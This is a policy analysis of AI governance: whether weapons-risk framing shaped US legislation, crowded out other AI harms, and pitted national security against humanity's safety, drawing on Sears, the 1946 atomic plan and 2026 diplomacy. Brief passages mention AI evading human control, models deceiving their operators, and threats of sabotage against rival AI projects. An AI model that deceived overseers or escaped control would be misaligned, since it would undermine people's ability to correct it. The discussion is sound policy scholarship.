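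On this evidence, the claim that large companies used the weapons frame to shut out small ones is weak. The claim that they have weakened rules is better supported, and the concern about open-weight models is serious even if everyone involved is sincere. A legislature can reduce the large companies' advantage without deciding what anyone intended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes one such attempt in SB 53, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers called CalCompute. Congress could likewise pay for smaller developers' compulsory tests and provide the secure facilities, so that they would not need their own cleared staff to get a model reviewed.

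## Whether the weapons frame crowded out other AI harms

Critics also say the weapons frame draws attention away from harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by hiring software, fake sexual images and chatbots that give teenagers dangerous advice. This criticism began as an objection to warnings about human extinction. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of an AI doomsday suited technology companies and shut other experts out of the debate. A UK House of Lords committee called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

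Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little evidence for this argument. They accept, for example, that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains the growth better than warnings of extinction do. They add that the extra money could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so they are not neutral observers, but it is fair of them to ask for evidence.

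The weapons frame could distract from other AI harms by making the public less worried about them, using up legislators' time, or narrowing what government bodies examine. Any one of these could happen without the others, which makes the question harder to answer.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how much those outcomes would matter.

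The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Repeat in the third study |
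|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction theory predicts. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and corrected for the few false positives that testing so many is likely to produce. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 just misses the usual threshold, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, and deserves more attention than the paper's confident title suggests.

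The drop did not reappear in the third study, though. The published P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way for that study's estimate, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Even the simple average of the two estimates is a drop of only about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

The weapons frame, however, usually describes a person misusing a tool, and it suggests a remedy, since security agencies already deal with such people. Readers may find a terrorist with a chatbot easier to imagine than a machine that escapes human control, so the frame could have a stronger effect on their concern about other AI harms. The effect could also be weaker if they assume the agencies have the threat under control.

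Ratings are also a weak test of crowding out, because people can rate every danger highly. Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through three years of news coverage. A stronger test would have people read about an attack planned with a chatbot and then divide a fixed budget among AI harms.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion as the experiments. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern, whereas warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organizations and were looking for messages that mobilize people. They did not measure whether one worry displaces another, but warnings that engage people so little are unlikely to displace their other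 concerns.

*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Searchlight Institute survey that found Americans' biggest concerns about AI were job losses, privacy and misinformation. By the time of the survey, companies and officials had been describing AI as a weapons risk for more than two years. The claim that extinction warnings reduce public concern about other harms is therefore probably false, and nobody has produced good evidence that weapons warnings reduce it.

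### Bills, laws and lawsuits

None of this evidence settles what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, notes that the experiments do not establish who sets agendas or where money, expertise and regulators' attention go.

Bills offer a rough measure of whether the weapons frame crowded out other AI harms in Congress. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), compiled by the law firm Steptoe, had 192 entries on 3 August 2026, which are sorted by subject below.

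| Subject | Bills | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | About 20 | One became law; another passed the Senate |
| Children and chatbots | 12 | One package passed the House |
| Jobs | About 10 | None passed either chamber |
| Frontier models and catastrophic risk | About 8 | One passed the House |
| Limits on military AI | 5 | None passed either chamber |
| Discrimination | 4 | None passed either chamber |

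The one law is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which also requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint. The bill that passed the Senate would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. The frontier bill that passed the House would only require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorists use generative AI.

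These figures need some caution because Steptoe selects the bills, some of them fit more than one row, and the list predates the newest frontier proposals. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so the count is a poor guide to hearings or the time that party leaders spend negotiating. Still, frontier risk accounts for about 4 per cent of the list, and Congress has done more about deepfakes by every measure in the table. Most of the 130 or so bills outside these categories concern matters such as chip exports, China, research and training. If something drew Congress's attention away from the harms of AI, it was more likely competition with China and the promotion of AI than concern about weapons.

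The bills' sponsors are better evidence than the totals, because senators who back weapons-related measures also work on other AI harms. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who want the Energy Department to test frontier models, also introduced a bill to make chatbots check their users' ages. Hawley has another bill, with the Democrat Mark Warner, that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, has bills on political deepfakes, children's chatbots and autonomous weapons. If the weapons frame had used up these senators' attention, they would presumably have dropped their other subjects. Their records fit the argument of the blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

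Discrimination has done worst, as the critics would predict. But the sponsors of those four bills are all Democrats in a Congress that Republicans control, and many Republicans see rules on bias as censorship. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that David Sacks promised to spare laws on children's online safety, but he made no such promise about civil rights. The party's view of each subject therefore seems to explain the difference without the weapons frame.

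That same month, a House subcommittee advanced 18 bills on online harms to children, some covering chatbots. The two broadest, on platform design and children's privacy, split the parties because they would override stronger state laws. Disagreement over overriding state laws has also held up the frontier bills.

States have meanwhile acted without Congress. CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* counts 345 technology laws in 48 states that year, 45 per cent more than in 2024. The count is not limited to AI, and most of the laws were narrow. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 chatbot companies to demand independent audits and warning labels, citing reports of deaths and hospital admissions.

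Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general did the same on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These cases, which do not concern pathogens, could cost the company more than anything Congress has passed.

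The claim about legislation is therefore a weak description of events so far. It could still come true through a bargain like the Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026, which could have overridden state rules on hiring software in exchange for federal protection against catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act of July was narrower, since it would override state rules only on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

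### Surveillance and targeting

The critics have a better case about government bodies, which have narrowed what they examine. The renamed British and American AI institutes, for example, no longer list discrimination or individual rights among their priorities. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes how definitions can cause this narrowing. If "AI safety" means preventing catastrophe, the field excludes research on present harms and the people who know most about them.

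In the most detailed critique, *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue that officials worried so much about AI helping someone build a CBRN weapon that they neglected AI's use by armed forces. They are mainly concerned with intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), which involves finding people and things and deciding which to attack. Their examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel used in Gaza and that they link to heavy civilian casualties.

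They argue that concern about CBRN led mainly to computing thresholds and proposals to keep model weights secret, and that these rules missed military uses. Almost no model passed the threshold in Biden's order at the time, and an army can adapt a smaller model for a narrow task such as picking out vehicles.

The last step concerns personal data. Developers train commercial models on information about ordinary people, which also helps a military or a hostile state identify and track them. An attacker can sometimes extract this data just by questioning a model, so securing the weights does not solve the problem. Khlaaf and colleagues would remove personal data from training sets, and they think military systems may need to be entirely separate from commercial models.

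Khlaaf and colleagues are right that a rule about what a terrorist might learn from a chatbot does not restrict how an army uses one. Their evidence that concern about terrorists led to neglect of military uses is weaker. The Pentagon had revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, and Biden's October 2024 memorandum came with a separate framework for the government's own security uses of AI. Khlaaf and colleagues also acknowledge that the systems used in Gaza were not foundation models. Their 2024 case against commercial models therefore relied partly on extrapolation, which they objected to in the CBRN debate.

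The extrapolation has held up well. The Pentagon put Google's Gemini on its internal AI platform in December 2025. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that in May it announced agreements with large technology companies to run commercial AI on classified networks. Congress has added a few safeguards. The defence act it passed in December 2025 requires intelligence agencies to track how safe, effective and fair their models are, though Lau and colleagues call its restrictions on AI "very limited".

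All five bills in Steptoe's list that would restrict military AI date from 2026. One, from Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would ban most autonomous weapons and the use of AI to choose nuclear targets or conduct domestic surveillance. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons became public early that year and probably did more to prompt such bills than years of criticism had. The CBRN debate evidently did not stop legislators from taking up military AI once they had a reason to.

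Alarm about AI may also increase support for its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its use by the military. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people who think AI is powerful and expect other states to arm themselves with it may not want their own country to go without it. The result is a correlation and concerns AI risk in general, so it cannot show that weapons language increases support for military AI. But it gives some reason to doubt that alarm about AI will reduce that support.

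### Safety thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) also accuse AI companies and safety organizations of changing what "safety" means. In nuclear power and aviation, a society first decides how much risk it will accept. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays below that level in a particular use.

The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Industrial standards also set numerical limits, the strictest of which allows a safety system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

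Frontier AI developers mostly test their models' capabilities. A capability test might ask whether a model knows enough chemistry to help a poisoner. If the same model were part of a targeting system, a safety engineer would ask how often it mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, and whether the public has agreed to that error rate. A good result on the first test is no evidence of a good result on the second. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that officials will treat one as a substitute for the other, and they say a Pentagon task force and Britain's AI Security Institute have followed the capabilities approach. They also object that companies are choosing the acceptable level of risk themselves, a decision Starr thought a democracy should not leave to its engineers.

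This argument is persuasive about what capability tests leave out, but less convincing about why defence departments might accept weaker evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves put much of the blame on fear of losing an arms race with China, which would push a military to adopt AI quickly even if nobody had ever mentioned bioweapons. They also dismiss dangerous capabilities as speculative, but Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face have made that view outdated, so governments need both kinds of test.

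### What official documents emphasize

If concern about weapons had come to dominate official thinking, policy documents should show it. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed texts from the United States, the European Union and China dated 2023 to 2025. They linked terms that occurred within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict, then looked for the terms with the most links.

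In the American texts these were "risk", "AI", "right" and "privacy". Another measure, which gives more weight to links with other influential terms, put education, employment and finance at the top. None of the roughly 50 American terms listed is a word for a weapon. "Safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability", so the texts seem to treat safety as whether a product works. European texts associated safety with health and built their rules around certifying products. Chinese texts used one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and associated it most closely with social stability.

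Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. Their American results suggest that weapons had not displaced all other concerns in written policy. These results are consistent with Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's earlier finding that Biden's order mostly used the language of risk.

This evidence has gaps, however. Guo and Zhang name only a few example documents, one of which is Biden's revoked order. Their software recognized multi-word terms from a prepared dictionary, so a phrase such as "biological weapon" may be missing from the results because it wasn't in the dictionary. The period they studied also ends before the events of 2026, and published texts don't show what agencies examine in secret or how they spend their money. An agency can write at length about privacy while spending its testing budget on pathogens.

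### Loss of control and ordinary harms

Defenders of the weapons frame can reply that it opened the way for oversight of other dangers. The legislative treatment of loss of control partly supports them, since the first Senate framework left it out but later bills listed it beside weapons. Warner's Secure AI Development Act of 2026 would give a government AI security centre access to frontier models at least 21 days before release and create a public-sector database of safety as well as security incidents.

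The hard part of testing an unreleased model is getting access, secure computers and skilled staff. A team that has all three can check whether the model deceives its operators as well as whether it knows virology.

The weapons frame only partly explains why legislators worried about losing control of AI. Warnings that AI might escape human control were prominent before Amodei testified to the Senate about bioweapons, and the incidents of July 2026 would have alarmed legislators anyway. Biden's order listed evading human control alongside weapons from the start. Weapons language probably helped get the concern heard in committees that found talk of rogue machines hard to take seriously.

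The help does not extend much further. Access to a frontier model before release reveals very little about how an employer will use hiring software, which may run on a small model that no frontier rule covers. The critics are therefore partly right about official scope. Testing bodies did narrow their work, and the weapons frame influenced which topics they kept, but party politics was a bigger reason they dropped the others. The frame widened oversight only to dangers that, like weapons, are sudden and catastrophic.

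Other AI harms need different tools, and some have already been proposed. Representative Sara Jacobs, who helped draft the SAFE AI Act, has a separate bill that would let agencies write rules for algorithms likely to contribute to violations of laws they already enforce. A labour or housing regulator could use that power without testing a frontier model.

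## National security or the safety of humanity

Officials justified most American measures since 2023 as protecting the United States, and some of those measures treated foreigners as the danger. A government focused on protecting its own country may try to build the most powerful AI first. The extinction statement of May 2023 presented AI as a danger to everyone, and a government that shares this fear has a reason to agree on limits with its rivals.

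### Security claims larger than a nation

In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver give two reasons why states and similar groups dominate security politics. These groups can easily present each other as threats, and anyone who speaks for something smaller or larger, such as one person or the whole world, has trouble finding an audience. Humanity has no equivalent of a president who can ask a nation to defend itself.

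They introduced the term "macrosecuritization" for security claims on a larger scale, which can draw many smaller ones together. In the Cold War, for example, each bloc claimed to defend a way of life for people everywhere and drew local conflicts from Korea to Angola into the larger struggle. A claim that humanity is in danger from its own technology is harder to sustain, perhaps because it lacks the enemy that each bloc had. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that a clear opponent strengthens a nation's sense of identity.

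### Sears on rivalry between great powers

In his doctoral dissertation, political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to protect humanity from dangers it creates. He studied three cases closely: international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI (from 2014). He says macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do too little to reduce the danger.

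*Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) lists how Sears sorted his wider set of cases. The great powers agreed to act on biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, and nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. They did not agree on international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss or AI.

Sears attributed the difference to competition between two accounts of the same danger, one about humanity and one about the nation. According to his dissertation abstract, reproduced in the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, three conditions affect which account wins: the stability of the balance of power, the strength of the domestic groups on each side, and political leaders' beliefs about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

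His measure of success is a problem. If success means that the great powers agree, it is almost true by definition that agreement leads to success. If it means that the danger shrinks, some of the cases he counts as successes look doubtful, especially biological weapons. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They look for the cause in ideas about time, since people who accept a warning of extinction must also accept that humanity's future may be finite.

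Another objection is that speaking for humanity gives the speaker power. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a policy built on Sears's ideas would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Sears had similar doubts, and Belfield quotes him asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" The question applies to the AI company heads who signed the extinction statement.

### The plan for atomic energy, 1946

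The failure Sears studied most closely began with scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. Many of them argued that no nation could keep the bomb to itself for long and that only international control would prevent a ruinous war. In March 1946 a State Department report, shaped largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, turned this argument into a plan. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. A government that wanted a bomb would first have to seize a plant, and every other country would see it happen, so countries would not have to trust each other's intentions.

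Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed as his negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Baruch had added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working.

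Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss controls. Each government asked the other to accept a period of weakness. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

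Baruch named humanity as the referent object, but his main audience was a rival government that saw the plan as a way to preserve an American monopoly. This fits Sears's explanation well, but the great powers may never have accepted that humanity was at risk. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a 2026 journal article building on Sears, describes Truman as only half persuaded and finds no sign that Stalin ever considered international control. It adds that people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity when it was new, and that by the time most of them recognized the danger, governments had built their defences around it.

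### A "Manhattan Project" for AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He predicted that AI would soon exceed human abilities in every area and give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He argued that the American government would therefore have to take charge of the work, as it had with the atomic bomb. He also defended racing on safety grounds. A country one or two years ahead of its rivals, rather than one or two months, could spend perhaps six months making its system safe without losing its lead.

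That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which makes companies fill those orders before any others. The rating system is based on the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to impose his reporting duty. Three days before the commission published its report, Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping had agreed at a summit in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

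Gideon Futerman used Sears's work to criticize Aschenbrenner's essay. He argued that the essay would help to start the race with China it predicted if it persuaded officials that the race was inevitable. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". The counts prove little, since Aschenbrenner discussed the danger of losing control of AI at some length.

Futerman's point about the lead is better. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government to slow down just when it believes national survival depends on staying ahead. The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because the United States started it out of fear of a German bomb and carried on after Germany surrendered. A secret national project might also frighten a rival into attacking first. Chinese leaders might strike the data centres if they believed American AI was about to make their nuclear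 deterrent useless. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also raise this danger.

Aschenbrenner considered an agreement with China but rejected it as unstable. He argued that a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months, so each side would expect the other to cheat. Futerman replied that few countries could afford a secret project and that good surveillance might detect one. He is probably right that surveillance could find the data centres, since one that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But outside observers cannot tell what the chips are computing, so an agreement would need inspectors or a technical substitute. Futerman also noted that nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to give up a weapon it already had, which is what the Soviet Union wanted the United States to do in 1946.

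### How the weapons analogy supports both sides

Both men drew on the history of the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers do too, some to plan for rivalry and others to manage risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) does both. It argues that states compete because nobody else will protect them, not because they want to dominate, and that bids for supremacy in AI would be destabilizing. It therefore proposes deterring such bids by threatening sabotage, much as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack.

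Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* warns that comparing AI to a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind the arms race, and argues that nuclear winter is a better comparison. This changes the politics because a country that set its enemy's cities on fire could ruin its own harvests, so even leaders who do not care about humanity would have a reason to avoid it.

So the analogy supports a race if a weapon's user can expect to escape its effects, and limits if not. The dangers that officials group together as AI weapons risks differ in this respect. A government can use a cyberattack against a rival with little direct harm to itself, so it has a reason to want the best hacking model and to keep it. But a contagious pathogen could spread back to the country that released it, and an AI system that nobody controls would first endanger the country that built it. Winning a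 race would do little to protect against either.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". It cites Vice President Vance's 2025 Paris speech, in which he warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" using AI as a weapon. Companies have made the same connection. Amazon told the government that year that open markets and "technological dynamism" best served national security. But the argument against regulation did not stop the same administration from using national security to justify testing American models in 2026 and restricting exports of two of them that June.

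### National measures that protect other countries

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more optimistic than Futerman about national security. They argue that the effect of securitization depends more on how a government describes the threat and responds to it than on whether it says it is protecting the nation or humanity. Building on Buzan and Wæver, they distinguish between cases where states share a definition of the threat and cases where they define each other as the threat.

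Suppose the United States fears that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen, and requires developers to limit what their models reveal about biology. The rule is meant to protect the United States, but it also protects people in other countries because a pathogen can spread anywhere. Several governments might adopt similar rules because none of them wants private groups to have such weapons. They could then negotiate over whatever they could not manage alone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think this is often easier than starting with a treaty, because a state already has the officials, laws and public support to act at home.

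They also apply the argument to rivalry between states. If Washington made AI companies guard their model weights from China, the same security would also protect the weights from terrorists. But some measures have no such side benefit. A state that wants a military advantage will spend more, take less care and find it harder to reach agreements with other states.

The bioweapons filters on Claude fit the optimistic case, since they apply to users everywhere. But an attacker can still use an open-weight model from another country, or order DNA from a company abroad that does not screen. These gaps support the second half of the argument, because they give a government that has acted at home a selfish reason to want other governments to do the same. The export order of June 2026, which cut off allies too, did not benefit other countries as the filters do.

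### What happened with biological weapons

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells support their argument with the Biological Weapons Convention. By their account, states gave up their biological weapons for national security reasons before they negotiated the treaty. The United States ended its programme so that such weapons would be less likely to spread to its adversaries, and the whole world became safer.

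The first part is roughly right for two countries. Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s and proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. President Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in November 1969, after talks had begun. His decision probably made the treaty possible. He gave up little, because the country had nuclear weapons and its generals had limited use for biological ones.

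The Soviet Union broke the pattern by signing the treaty in 1972 and then secretly expanding its work. Belfield calls its biological weapons programme the largest ever, and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

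The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Soviet scientists who later left the country said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. That history shows why the provision in Biden's 2024 memorandum about keeping other countries from mistaking classified biological tests for weapons work matters in practice. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections, partly to protect its biodefence research and its companies' commercial secrets. AI developers and security agencies would have the same objections to inspections of their own work.

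The convention is therefore evidence that national action can lead to an agreement, but not that the agreement made everyone safer, at least while the Soviet programme lasted. It still had some value, because it established a rule that few governments openly question, and nobody knows how many programmes would exist without it. Yet Paxton and Yassif note in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that the threat continues despite a ban in force since 1975.

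A policy based on national interest can also change when the interest does. According to the Hoover Institution (2025), one of Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons may be weakening, because differences in DNA might one day let an attacker target particular people or groups. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) in effect argues that national security and the safety of humanity cannot remain separate forever, since a catastrophe for humanity would also defeat survival, the main purpose of national security. That is true, but each government can still hope that the catastrophe will not happen while it is in office.

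### International proposals in 2026

On 30 November 2026 British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans should always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents this as an urgent core principle. Burnham wants an agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies, which includes the United States, China and Russia. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

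Burnham's referent object was humanity, but he proposed risk-management remedies. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he described signs that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. The AI Security Institute added that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The institute, whose mandate ministers had rewritten around national security, was thus supplying evidence for an international agreement, much as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would hope.

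At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi had already agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that they also planned a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round of talks in November. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

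The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the Lima agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to glancing at a screen. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work, and that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

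Sears would have expected these to be the easiest promises to make. An incident channel would not weaken either government's military, and no general wants to lose control of the army's weapons. The independent checks in Burnham's compact would be a harder test, because they could require each country to let outsiders examine models it considers a national advantage.
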